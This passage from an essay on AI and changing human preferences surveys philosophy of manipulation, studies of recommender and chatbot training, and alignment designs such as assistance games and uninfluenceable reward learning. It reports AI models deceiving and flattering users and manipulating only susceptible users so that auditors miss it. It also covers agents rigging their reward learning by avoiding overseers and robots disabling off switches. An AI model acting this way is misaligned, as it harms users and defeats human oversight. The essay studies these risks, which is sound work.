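| If she leads life A | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life B | 8 | 6 |

She would prefer A whichever life she led, since 0 is more than −2 and 8 is more than 6. So by the principle about preferences, A is better for her. But she would be indifferent to A while leading A, and she would favour B while leading B. By the principle about favouring, B is good for her and A is not, so A can't be better.

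Full information would help only some people. A bachelor who only wants a marriage he would enjoy might stop wanting to marry if he learned that he would dislike being married. But Bykvist points out that a person's ideals don't depend on her continuing to hold them. Someone who wants to be honest wants to be honest even in a future in which she has stopped caring about it. Derek's ambition seems to be of this kind.

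Bykvist concludes that we should give up the principle about preferences and count only how a person feels about her life while she is leading it. Life B is then better, because we compare the 6 with the 0 and ignore the other two numbers. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) applies the same idea to prudent choice.

This view explains why it seems wrong to push Derek into a life he would dislike. It has trouble with Bob, who rates his life more highly as a conspiracy theorist than he did before, and with the honest woman. If an assistant made her dishonest and she was perfectly happy about it, the view implies that she is no worse off, however much she had dreaded the change. Bykvist can avoid these results, because the argument assumes that the attitudes in question are already rational, autonomous and authentic, and converted Bob's may not be. But then the verdict about Bob depends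 mostly on that assumption, and we still need a test for whether an attitude is authentic. When a person would favour both lives, the view also requires us to compare how strongly the different possible selves favour theirs, and Bykvist grants that such comparisons are controversial.

### A person as a committee

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a book on this problem, after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. He asks whether he should have relied on the values he held then, which might have favoured staying child-free, or on those he would have had as a parent. He answers by treating himself as a group of past, present and future selves and combining their values in a weighted average.

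Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man's present self gives a life with a child 4 and a life without one 7. If he adopts, his later self will give that life 9, and if he doesn't, his later self will still give his life 7. With a weight of w on the present self and the rest on the later one:

```
adopt              4w + 9(1 − w)  =  9 − 5w
do not adopt       7w + 7(1 − w)  =  7
```

He should adopt if w is less than 0.4. This avoids giving any one self complete control and shows exactly where two people who disagree about the decision might differ.

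But the decision now depends on w, and it isn't obvious how to set it. Pettigrew spends the second half of the book on the weights. The calculation also needs a common scale, because if parents tend to use higher numbers, the later self's 9 may mean no more than the present self's 7. Another difficulty is that this man's choice determines which later self will exist, whereas the members of a real committee exist whatever the committee decides. He can therefore bring about a more enthusiastic member and then count that member's vote.

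A man deciding about his own life can perhaps accept this, but it is much more dangerous when an AI system chooses for him. We can apply the same method to Bob over three steps, giving a weight of w to original Bob and the rest to the Bob he becomes. On this weighted average, always showing him conspiracy theories scores 300 − 600w and leaving him alone scores 30, so converting him scores higher whenever w is less than 0.45. Pettigrew could reply that a self produced by manipulation should get little or no weight. That is plausible, but we would have to identify manipulation before we could apply it.

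Carroll and colleagues suspect that there is no definitive answer to which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another through changes of heart without a theory of how to do it, just as societies hold elections even though no voting system satisfies every reasonable condition. The comparison is encouraging only up to a point, because voters know that they disagree and can argue with one another, while original Bob can't argue with converted Bob.

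### Feelings that seem like one's own

Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective AI Safety* that a person may not sense that anything is wrong when a system has changed her feelings. They use the term *affective self-alienation* for a gradual process in which someone's emotional responses come to reflect the system's influence instead of her own history of caring about things. She still experiences the emotions as hers, and they may feel entirely authentic.

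They compare this with adaptive preferences, but see an important difference. The fox's wants changed because he had no way to reach the grapes, and someone could point this out to him. A companion chatbot can leave all of Tom's options open while changing how he feels about them. His friends still live nearby and would probably answer if he wrote. Ifländer and colleagues add that emotions also guide attention. As Tom comes to care less about his friends, he notices less often that he hasn't heard from them, so he has fewer occasions to miss them, which might have led him to question the change. No fact contradicts his lack of interest, whereas users who wrongly believe they are under surveillance can run into evidence against that belief.

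This argument is conceptual and has not been tested experimentally by Ifländer and colleagues. It helps explain why Tom's contentment is weak evidence that he is no worse off. But his contentment is not evidence that he is worse off either, because people's feelings also change gradually and without their noticing in good cases. A widow recovering from grief, perhaps with a therapist's help, may think of her husband less each month and feel that this is natural. Ifländer and colleagues define affective harm to include harm that the person doesn't recognise, so the person's denial can't rule it out. The definition has to include such harm if the argument is right, but this lets an outsider call almost any change of heart a harm.

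A record from before the change would help a little. If Tom had written down two years ago what mattered to him, he could read it now and see what he had stopped caring about. The record wouldn't prove that his earlier preferences were right, and holding him to it would lock them in. But it would let Tom consider the change himself, which he is unlikely to do unless something draws his attention to it.

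## Manipulation: how learning what people want can turn into changing it

If the chatbot manipulated Tom into losing interest in his friends, most people would give his present contentment less weight. But friends, teachers and therapists also change what people want, so we first need a way to tell manipulation from other kinds of influence.

### What makes influence manipulative

In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), Robert Noggle imagines that Irving wants Tonya to do something but has failed to convince her with reasons. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. People call all of these manipulation. None of them is rational persuasion or coercion, but it is hard to say what else they have in common.

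The suggestion that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning is too narrow. It would fit subliminal advertising if that worked as well as people imagine, but none of Irving's tactics switches off Tonya's reasoning completely, and some manipulation depends on the victim's reasoning. If a politician with no religious beliefs quotes the Bible to win over religious voters, it works only because they infer that he is like them. Widening the definition to cover every non-rational influence would make it too broad, since it would then include dressing up for a job interview.

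Another suggestion is that manipulation makes someone's reasoning worse, by tricking them into a false belief, an exaggerated fear or more guilt than they should feel. This covers much of what Irving might do, but not simple pressure. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone isn't hiding anything, and they may give in without believing anything false. *Interpersonal Manipulation* also rejects the trickery view, though it grants that the view explains many standard cases. Some philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, which covers the examples but doesn't explain why the two belong together.

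*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four further conditions that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might include.

The first is an incentive, which a system has if influencing people increases the reward it receives in training. A system might never act on its incentive, perhaps because it had too little data to discover a tactic that works, and an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance. An incentive is therefore only a warning sign, but it is a useful one because designers can sometimes remove it.

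Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, without claiming that it has a mind like ours. One test is to block a tactic that has been working and see whether the system finds another way to influence the person. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests instead attributing intent based on the designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. This is easier to apply, but it mostly tells us whom to blame. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that even a human manipulator need only intend some result and be reckless about how to get it. That seems to fit trained systems better, since training for high ratings rewards a system however it obtains them.

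Influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, because someone who knows about the influence has been either persuaded, if they accept it, or coerced, if they don't. This leaves out guilt trips, whose targets usually know what is happening, dislike it and are still free to refuse. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that fails in such cases.

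A definition of manipulation could also require harm, but then identifying manipulation would require first deciding which changes leave a person worse off. Some researchers avoid this by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. This definition would include a tutoring system that orders exercises to improve a pupil's understanding, even though the pupil wants it to do that.

Manipulation seems best defined as influence that works by bypassing or subverting a person's judgement, with harm treated as a separate question. The boundary is still vague, but incentives help predict manipulation, and covertness is often evidence of it.

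### Acting badly by one's own standards

Armstrong and Mindermann propose a more mathematical definition in an appendix to their impossibility paper. A system *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own policy leads to a large decision loss under that function. In their example, a system shows people manipulative adverts and infers from their purchases that they really like the products.

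Suppose an app has learned that Alice gives in to burgers when she is tired. She would have ordered the salad tonight, but the app sends her an advert at nine o'clock and she orders the burger. If her reward function scores the salad at 0.6 and the burger at 0.1, as in the earlier example, the advert leaves her 0.5 worse off and counts as an override. If the scores are the other way round, it leaves her 0.5 better off.

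Three accounts fit what she did:

| What Alice wants | What the advert did to her judgement | Did the app override her? |
|---|---|---|
| A burger, once she has seen the advert | Nothing | No |
| A burger, once she has seen the advert | Disabled it, but she happened to order what she wanted | No |
| The salad, with or without the advert | Disabled it | Yes |

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that we can't rule out any of these accounts from her behaviour. To choose the last one, we need a normative assumption, such as that an advert with no new information doesn't change what she really wants. So a company could not use the definition to detect manipulation from sales records alone.

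The definition is also very broad. It measures the loss against the best thing the system could have done, so merely failing to help someone may count as overriding them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that there is no natural default to compare with. The same problem arose when advice was judged against the best available advice, which made nearly all advice count as harmful.

They also show that a system trying to serve someone could have a reason to override them. Suppose an assistant is 99 per cent sure what Alice wants, and can achieve a total of 10 by helping her honestly. It could instead make her crave a phone game that is very easy to supply. By the reward function it believes in, this would be worth 9.5. But it gives a 1 per cent chance to another reward function, which agrees with the first unless she has been overridden and then scores the game at 100. The expected totals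 are:

```
help her honestly     10
make her crave it     0.99 × 9.5  +  0.01 × 100  =  10.405
```

The assistant would do better by creating the craving, even though it thinks this is probably not what Alice wants. It can also choose which craving to create, so it can search for one that gives this result. If she is not fully rational, the assistant could gain by taking over her decisions even if it were certain of her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their mathematics leaves out mental integrity and self-determination, which most people would mention first in objecting to this.

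### How the incentive arises

Today's recommender systems and chatbots can come to manipulate people by a simpler route, which needs no theory of what anyone wants:

1. A system collects data on how people respond, and learns to predict what a particular person will click, buy or rate highly.
2. Training strengthens whatever behaviour tends to produce those responses.
3. Some behaviour changes people so that they respond more readily later. If this earns more in total than serving them as they are, training favours it.
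4. Nobody has to plan any of this. It is enough that the system tried such behaviour on some users and received more reward.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman clicks on 30 per cent of posts when her feed is varied. She clicks on only 20 per cent of angry political posts, but after seeing ten of them she is worked up enough to click on 60 per cent. For a session of n posts, where n is at least 10, the expected clicks are:

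```
varied feed    0.3n
angry feed     2 + 0.6(n − 10)
```

After ten posts, the varied feed has 3 clicks and the angry feed has 2. The angry feed overtakes it at the fourteenth post and leads 26 to 15 after 50 posts. A system that optimised only for the next click would never show her the first angry post. Carroll and colleagues point out that platforms have considered optimising for longer-term results, partly to reduce clickbait, and that this would give systems more opportunity to manipulate users gradually. Short-sighted systems also carry some risk, because engineers who repeatedly retrain them and keep whichever version earns most may select for the same long-term effects.

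Language models can also learn manipulation by imitation, since novels and internet arguments contain many examples of it. They could learn it this way even without an incentive to manipulate.

This differs from a seller or campaigner deliberately exploiting the same data. A seller who tells an advertising system to find Alice when she is tired has chosen to take advantage of her, and there may be written evidence of that choice. In the unplanned case, the only instruction may have been to increase clicks, and the engineers may be horrified by the result. The distinction matters for assigning blame and for legal prohibitions that depend on purpose, but Alice may see exactly the same posts in both cases.

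*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) simulates deliberate manipulation, in which a designer rewards a recommender for pushing users towards political extremes. The recommender seemed to win users' trust before showing them extreme content. It moved at least half of the simulated centrists to one extreme or the other, although nearly half of the centrists stopped using the recommender.

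Knowing more about individuals may make both versions easier. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a model trained on average preferences serves nobody very well, but lists psychological manipulation among the risks of personalization. A model that can predict which explanations a person will find clear may also be able to predict which appeals they will find hard to resist.

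### Recommenders that shift simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied unplanned manipulation. They imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because he noticed his friends in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. An accurate model of the situation therefore has to include each user's actual interests, which the system never observes.

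Kasirzadeh and Evans represent this in a causal diagram:

```
recommendation  →  user's hidden interests  →  later clicks  →  reward
```

Because this path exists, a system can increase its reward by changing people's interests, even if it has no representation of those interests. Designers can't remove the path just by giving the system different data, because the path runs through the user.

To see whether an ordinary algorithm would find this path, they built a small simulation of a feed with political content. They used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action by trial and error. The algorithm consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, because they then responded more reliably to later ones that matched their new views.

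This is good evidence that polarisation can arise without anyone aiming for it, but poor evidence about how much real feeds polarise people, because the researchers chose how easily the simulated users would change their minds. Real platforms have had to adjust their rankings to hold back clickbait and angry posts, and Carroll and colleagues regard this as some evidence that recommenders learn potentially manipulative behaviour. But such posts may get more clicks without changing what people want.

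### Chatbots trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested the same idea on chatbots. They trained small language models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like chats and booking help. The models reliably learned to game the feedback. Some told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In one therapy conversation, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

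The most worrying result came from a version in which only 2 per cent of users would reward such behaviour. The models learned to recognise those users and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Training would favour this because a model that manipulated everyone would lose the approval of the other 98 per cent, while one that adapts to the user can please them all. The problem is also hard to find, because an auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

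Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation. The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Real people may give fewer signs that they are susceptible, and commercial developers don't train on user approval alone.

Later work partly supports the result. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, although the researchers had told the models to stick to the truth. The shopping experiment described earlier found that real people also fared worse with chatbots trained on immediate ratings. But in the study of Claude conversations, selecting answers with a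 preference model that also favoured honesty barely changed the share that were disempowering. Training on approval can therefore produce manipulation, but how much depends on what else the developers reward.

*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a case in which this balance went wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

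The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings had probably increased flattery further because they can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, the model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

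This is unusually direct evidence from a widely used product, but it is the company's own explanation and doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o had learned to identify susceptible users, or that it lastingly changed what anyone wanted. Telling someone that a bad business plan is brilliant can subvert their judgement, but the update was available for only a few days, and we can learn more from the episode about how a model comes to flatter people than about what flattery does to them.

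### Measuring attempts and effects

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published a much larger study with real people, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues). It distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. *Process harm* is the wrong done by undermining someone's ability to reason and decide, whether or not the manipulation succeeds. *Outcome harm* occurs when manipulation changes what a person believes or does in a way that is bad for them.

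The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and gave each person a question about public policy, investment or health supplements. Participants first recorded their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either read a set of cards arguing mostly for one side or had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. In one conversation group, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they instead told it not to deceive people or invent facts.

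Afterwards participants recorded their view again. They could also act on it, for example by signing a petition, investing a small bonus or giving up part of their payment for a trial of a supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.

The table covers only participants who started on the side opposite the one the cards or the model argued for, and gives the share who switched. The percentages come from the study's published counts.

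| Topic | Cards | Chatbot not told to manipulate | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investment, both chatbots changed more minds than the cards did, and the difference between the two chatbots could have been chance. In the health study, only the chatbot told to manipulate did better than the cards. The effects on behaviour were generally weaker. About 61 per cent of people who had talked to a chatbot about investments risked some of their bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52 per cent of those who had read cards. The chatbots had no clear effect on donations to a campaign or payments for supplements.

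To measure process harm, Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to detect eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It detected at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of responses from the chatbot told to manipulate and 8.8 per cent of responses from the other chatbot, although the first changed hardly any more people's minds.

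People were less likely to move towards the model's side after conversations in which it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so after conversations in which it cast doubt on their sources of information or disparaged some group. The model may have tried guilt trips mainly on people who were already resisting, so this doesn't prove that they backfire.

The cue counts are also less certain than they look. The judging model was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples, but on a harder set it agreed with human labels only 57 per cent of the time. On a small sample from that set, experts agreed with the judging model only slightly more than chance, and they agreed with ordinary people even less. Such errors are unlikely to explain all of a threefold difference, but the exact rates could easily be wrong. If people can't agree on the difficult cases, the problem may be an unclear concept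 of manipulation as much as an inaccurate model.

In the policy study, participants gave the chatbot told to manipulate them an average of 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the other chatbot 4.25. They rated the first slightly less balanced, at 3.50 compared with 3.70. These ratings are perhaps the most relevant result for anyone who trains on user feedback, because a developer who looked only at helpfulness could not have told that one of the chatbots had instructions to manipulate people.

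But both chatbots were instructed to win people over. In additional conversations with simulated users, 22.3 per cent of responses contained a manipulative cue when the model had a side to argue for but no instruction to manipulate, compared with 1.9 per cent when it was only supposed to help the user decide. The study therefore shows that a model will use some of these tactics if it has a goal of pushing people in one direction, but it does not test whether training on ratings or clicks would give a model that goal.

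### Where evidence of persuasion falls short

Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" because it cannot separate manipulation from good arguments. A participant may have moved his money to the safer fund because the chatbot frightened him, or because it explained the risks better than a card could. They also did not measure outcome harm directly, since doing participants real harm would have been unethical, and someone who moved to the safer fund might have been better off.

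Akbulut and colleagues report that some studies have found language models more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade, but those results alone do not show that the models manipulated anyone. A large 2025 study found that a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how many facts its answers contained, which sounds more like rational persuasion than manipulation. But facts can also mislead, as when someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane tells her about several real, recent crashes.

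It is also unclear how much more persuasive a model becomes when it knows about the person it is talking to. One study found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were considerably more persuasive, while the 2025 study found only small effects from personalisation. These studies mostly concern brief exchanges, so they provide little evidence about how much a companion chatbot could influence Tom by drawing on two years of his conversations.

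A better test of manipulation would compare a model told to persuade people by any means with one told to use only accurate and balanced arguments for the same conclusion. If the first changed more minds, the extra changes would be fair evidence of manipulation. Researchers could also tell participants exactly how the model had tried to influence them and ask whether they still held their new views. Someone persuaded by a good argument usually has no reason to change back on learning that it was meant to persuade them. This second test could miss some manipulation, because people who were manipulated may go on defending their new opinions, as people sometimes defend choices they never made.

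### Wronging someone who is better off

Suppose Alice asks for a burger and her assistant falsely tells her that the burger bar is closed. She orders a salad, sleeps well and never finds out that the bar was open. Suppose too that she cares more about her health than the burger, so she is better off by her own reward function.

By Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, the assistant has not overridden her reward function, because the lie helped her act well by her own standards. If only the lie would have worked, telling her the truth would count as the override. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, the assistant caused her a process harm but no outcome harm. It may be clearer to say that the assistant wronged her without leaving her worse off, because on many theories of welfare her life went no worse. Someone who thinks that running one's own life is part of a good life could say that hers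 went slightly worse.

The assistant's lie wronged Alice even if it had no bad effects. She was entitled to decide what to eat, and the assistant decided for her while letting her think the choice was hers. She would have good reason to be angry if she found out, just as she would if a friend had read her diary and told nobody. She had once asked the assistant to refuse such requests, but the lie kept her from arguing with it or walking to the burger bar, as she could have done if it had refused openly.

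Her consent could change this. A smoker who asks a friend to hide his cigarettes and lie about where they are has agreed to the deception in advance, so the friend hardly wrongs him. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics.

Another objection is that some influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and patients are more likely to agree to it if they hear that 90 per cent survive than if they hear that 10 per cent die. If she must choose one wording, it may seem harmless to choose the one that leads to the better decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a man on a crowded underground train can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door. The reply is convincing, but it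 doesn't show that the surgeon does anything wrong if she gives both figures and mentions the survivors first to keep the patient calm.

The wrong of lying can also be outweighed. Most people would lie to someone standing on a bridge to stop him from jumping, and would think it right. Nothing comparable is at stake in Alice's dinner, but an assistant trained only on how healthy or satisfied its users are would be rewarded for the lie about the burger bar and would learn to repeat it.

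## Limiting a system's influence on the person it learns from

A company could stop its assistant from lying to Alice about the burger bar by penalising that lie in training, but the assistant might then learn a tactic that nobody thought to penalise. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that reduce a system's incentive to influence people, or that limit how much it can influence them.

### Staying uncertain about what the person wants

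*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, which only she knows. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function she might have, and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Researchers now call this an *assistance game*. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the idea as three principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

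Uncertainty can give the robot a reason to let people stop it. In an invented example, a robot assigns its plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Stopping is worth 0. The human knows whether the plan is good, but makes the wrong decision with probability e.

```
go ahead               0.6 × 10  −  0.4 × 10                    =  2
let the human decide   0.6 × 10 × (1 − e)  −  0.4 × 10 × e      =  6 − 10e
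```

The robot does better by letting her decide if her chance of error, e, is below 40 per cent. If it were certain that the plan was good, going ahead would be worth 10 and asking her only 10(1 − e), so it would override anyone who ever made mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational. If she isn't, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain whether the plan is good. Even that is not always enough, because in this example an uncertain robot would still go ahead if it thought she erred half the time.

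The game also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a person who makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, before a robot makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she makes two paperclips, the robot may conclude that she much prefers them and make 90, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

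What her behaviour reveals therefore depends on whether she is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's update depends on the whole policy it assumes she is following, as well as on the action it sees. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot always does worse when it mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching than when it mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour. That is a good reason for Alice's assistant not to treat her dinner orders as messages to it.

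### When the model of human error is wrong

The robot needs a list of possible reward functions, a starting probability for each, and a rule for how people make mistakes. The robot's uncertainty about the reward function doesn't protect it from an error in that rule.

Suppose Alice wants salads but gives in and orders a burger on seven evenings out of ten. Her assistant starts with even odds on whether she wants salads or burgers, and assumes that she orders what she wants 80 per cent of the time. After ten evenings:

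```
odds that she wants burgers  =  (0.8 / 0.2)^(7 − 3)  =  4^4  =  256 to 1
```

After a hundred such evenings, the odds are 4^40 to 1. The assistant began undecided and is now almost certain of something false, so it has little reason to ask her. Carey (2017) makes the general point in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot's beliefs need not converge on the truth when its model is wrong.

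The obvious fix is to make the assistant uncertain about Alice's mistakes too. It could consider both that she wants burgers and orders them 70 per cent of the time, and that she wants salads but gives in and orders burgers 70 per cent of the time. Both explanations predict the same orders, so her orders can't shift the odds between them from where the programmers set them, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect. This is still an improvement, because an assistant that knows it can't tell which explanation is right has a reason to keep asking.

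It is less clear how much a wrong model matters in practice. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a robot inferred rewards much better if it assumed the right *type* of irrationality, even when the details were only approximate. Irrational behaviour can even be more informative than rational behaviour, but only if the robot has a precise model of it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested combinations of human behaviour and robot model in a cooking game. When the human's choices were noisy and she wasn't teaching, the pair made the right recipe 48 per cent of the time if the robot had the right model of her, and 36 per cent if it expected a perfect teacher. When she taught without error and the robot expected this, they always succeeded. Teaching made more difference than the robot's model, so the result offers little reassurance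 about Alice, who isn't trying to teach anyone.

An assistant could avoid the problem by doing whatever it is told. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that in a simple repeated game, the best robot that infers what a person wants does at least as well on average as one that follows orders, and does better if the person makes mistakes. The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what the person might care about. A robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less often than it should, while one that allows for too many possible concerns obeys more. The paper concludes that imperfect robots should err on the side of obedience. This seems sensible, but it doesn't help with Alice, whose first instruction was to disobey later ones.

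Assistance games also assume that the human knows her reward function and that it never changes. The robot gains nothing by changing what Alice says, because its reward depends on what she really wants. But since the game treats what she really wants as fixed, it cannot represent a robot that changes it, which is what most people fear about Tom's chatbot.

### Learning that the agent cannot steer

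An agent that acts on its goals while still learning them may have a reason to interfere with what it learns. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) imagines an agent that is undecided between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and can produce either one cake or three deaths. It has worked out that its programmers would say cake is right if asked. The agent avoids asking them because it would then bake one cake and score 1, whereas if it stays undecided it can cause three deaths and score half of 3, or 1.5.

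Armstrong's remedy, *conservation of expected ethics*, resembles a rule about evidence. Someone who already knows that tomorrow's test will convince her it is raining should believe it today. Similarly, an agent that can predict what it will learn about its values should already have those values, so it can't gain by avoiding the lesson. The rule has to hold given any fact the agent might learn. Otherwise, the agent could still gain by avoiding a statement such as "the right option is the harder one", which doesn't favour cakes or deaths in advance.

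Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn this into two definitions. A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent discovers:

```
P(R | what the agent has seen)  =  sum over possible worlds of  P(R | world) × P(world | what it has seen)
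```

One example is a child who will adopt whichever career one of her parents recommends. She will score 10 if she adopts banking as her goal, because it is easy to succeed at, and 1 if she adopts medicine. Whether she can influence which goal she learns depends on what she knows about her parents.

| What the child knows | Kind of learning | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, but she doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable | Find out, by asking either of them |
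| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Influenceable but not riggable | Change the answer when they disagree, but not the average |
| Her mother will say banker and her father doctor | Riggable | Choose her career by choosing whom to ask |

In the last case she asks her mother, and she would do so even if asking lost her a point whichever career was right, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1. She would be giving up a point for a lesson whose content she already knows. Similarly, if burgers were easier for an assistant to supply, it could ask Alice at nine in the evening, instead of nine in the morning, what she wants for dinner.

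Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a small grid with a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask and to go straight to the money. This scored 4.9 by the agent's own undecided standard, but −0.1 by the standard either parent would have given it. The researchers built the grid to contain this trick, so the experiment shows only that an ordinary learning algorithm will find it when it is available.

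Preventing rigging is not enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the program can reverse its goal to making the other side win. Each colour is still equally likely to be its goal, so the process is not riggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program reverses the goal.

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the agent's goal on what it *would* have learned if it had followed some fixed default. For example, they could tell an agent to pursue the goal that somebody would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent could still write its own message, but doing so would not change its goal. Similarly, Alice's assistant would serve the wishes she would have expressed without it.

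This rule removes a reason for the system to change her answers, but the system may still have other reasons to change her as a person, as in the case of Derek the poet. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the rule also makes it harder for people to correct the system. Designers would have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. If an assistant serves the wishes Alice would have had without its influence, it will ignore her change of mind even when she changed it because the assistant taught her something true.

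### Looking less far ahead

A system's *optimisation horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards it tries to increase. Shortening it requires no knowledge of the person. Carroll and colleagues describe three ways in which the horizon affects influence. A system can't learn a tactic that takes more steps than its horizon. A longer horizon can make a tactic worthwhile by including later rewards that outweigh an early loss. It can also discourage influence, because some tactics reduce reward only later.

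The last effect is why short horizons don't always help. Suppose a reader gives a clickbait headline a 6, then trusts the site less and gives everything after it a 1. If the site shows only honest headlines, the reader gives each one a 3. The table compares this with the earlier case in which a system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

| Steps the system considers | Clickbait | Honest headlines | Converting Bob | Leaving Bob alone |
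|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 100 | 30 |

With these numbers, the system has an incentive to use clickbait if it plans one or two steps ahead, and to convert the person if it plans three or more, so no horizon prevents both. With other numbers some horizon might, but a designer would have to know how soon each kind of influence increases reward, and a real feed has many kinds. Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of cases, that if a changed person eventually yields more reward per step than an unchanged one, a long enough horizon always gives the system an incentive to change them.

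A short horizon is still a reasonable precaution for a system that recommends songs, because planning further ahead improves the service little. It is less suitable for a tutor, because some of what pupils most need takes weeks to show results.

### Penalising and capping changes in preference

Designers can also measure how far a system moves people's preferences and count this against it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and two others trained a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They penalised recommenders for causing preference shifts outside the range they considered safe, such as the shifts that would occur without the system's interference. In simulations, these recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged. The researchers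 could check the simulated users' preferences, which they couldn't do with real users.

In its simplest form, the penalty is:

```
score  =  reward  −  λ × (distance between the person's preferences and the baseline)
```

The system can still influence the person if the reward is high enough. In the earlier example of the angry feed, 50 angry posts brought 26 clicks, while a varied feed brought 15. If the angry feed moves the reader by 0.5 and the penalty applies once at the end, λ has to exceed 22 to make the varied feed better. Over 200 posts, the angry feed leads by 56 clicks, so λ has to exceed 112. A penalty large enough for a short session can therefore be too small for a long one.

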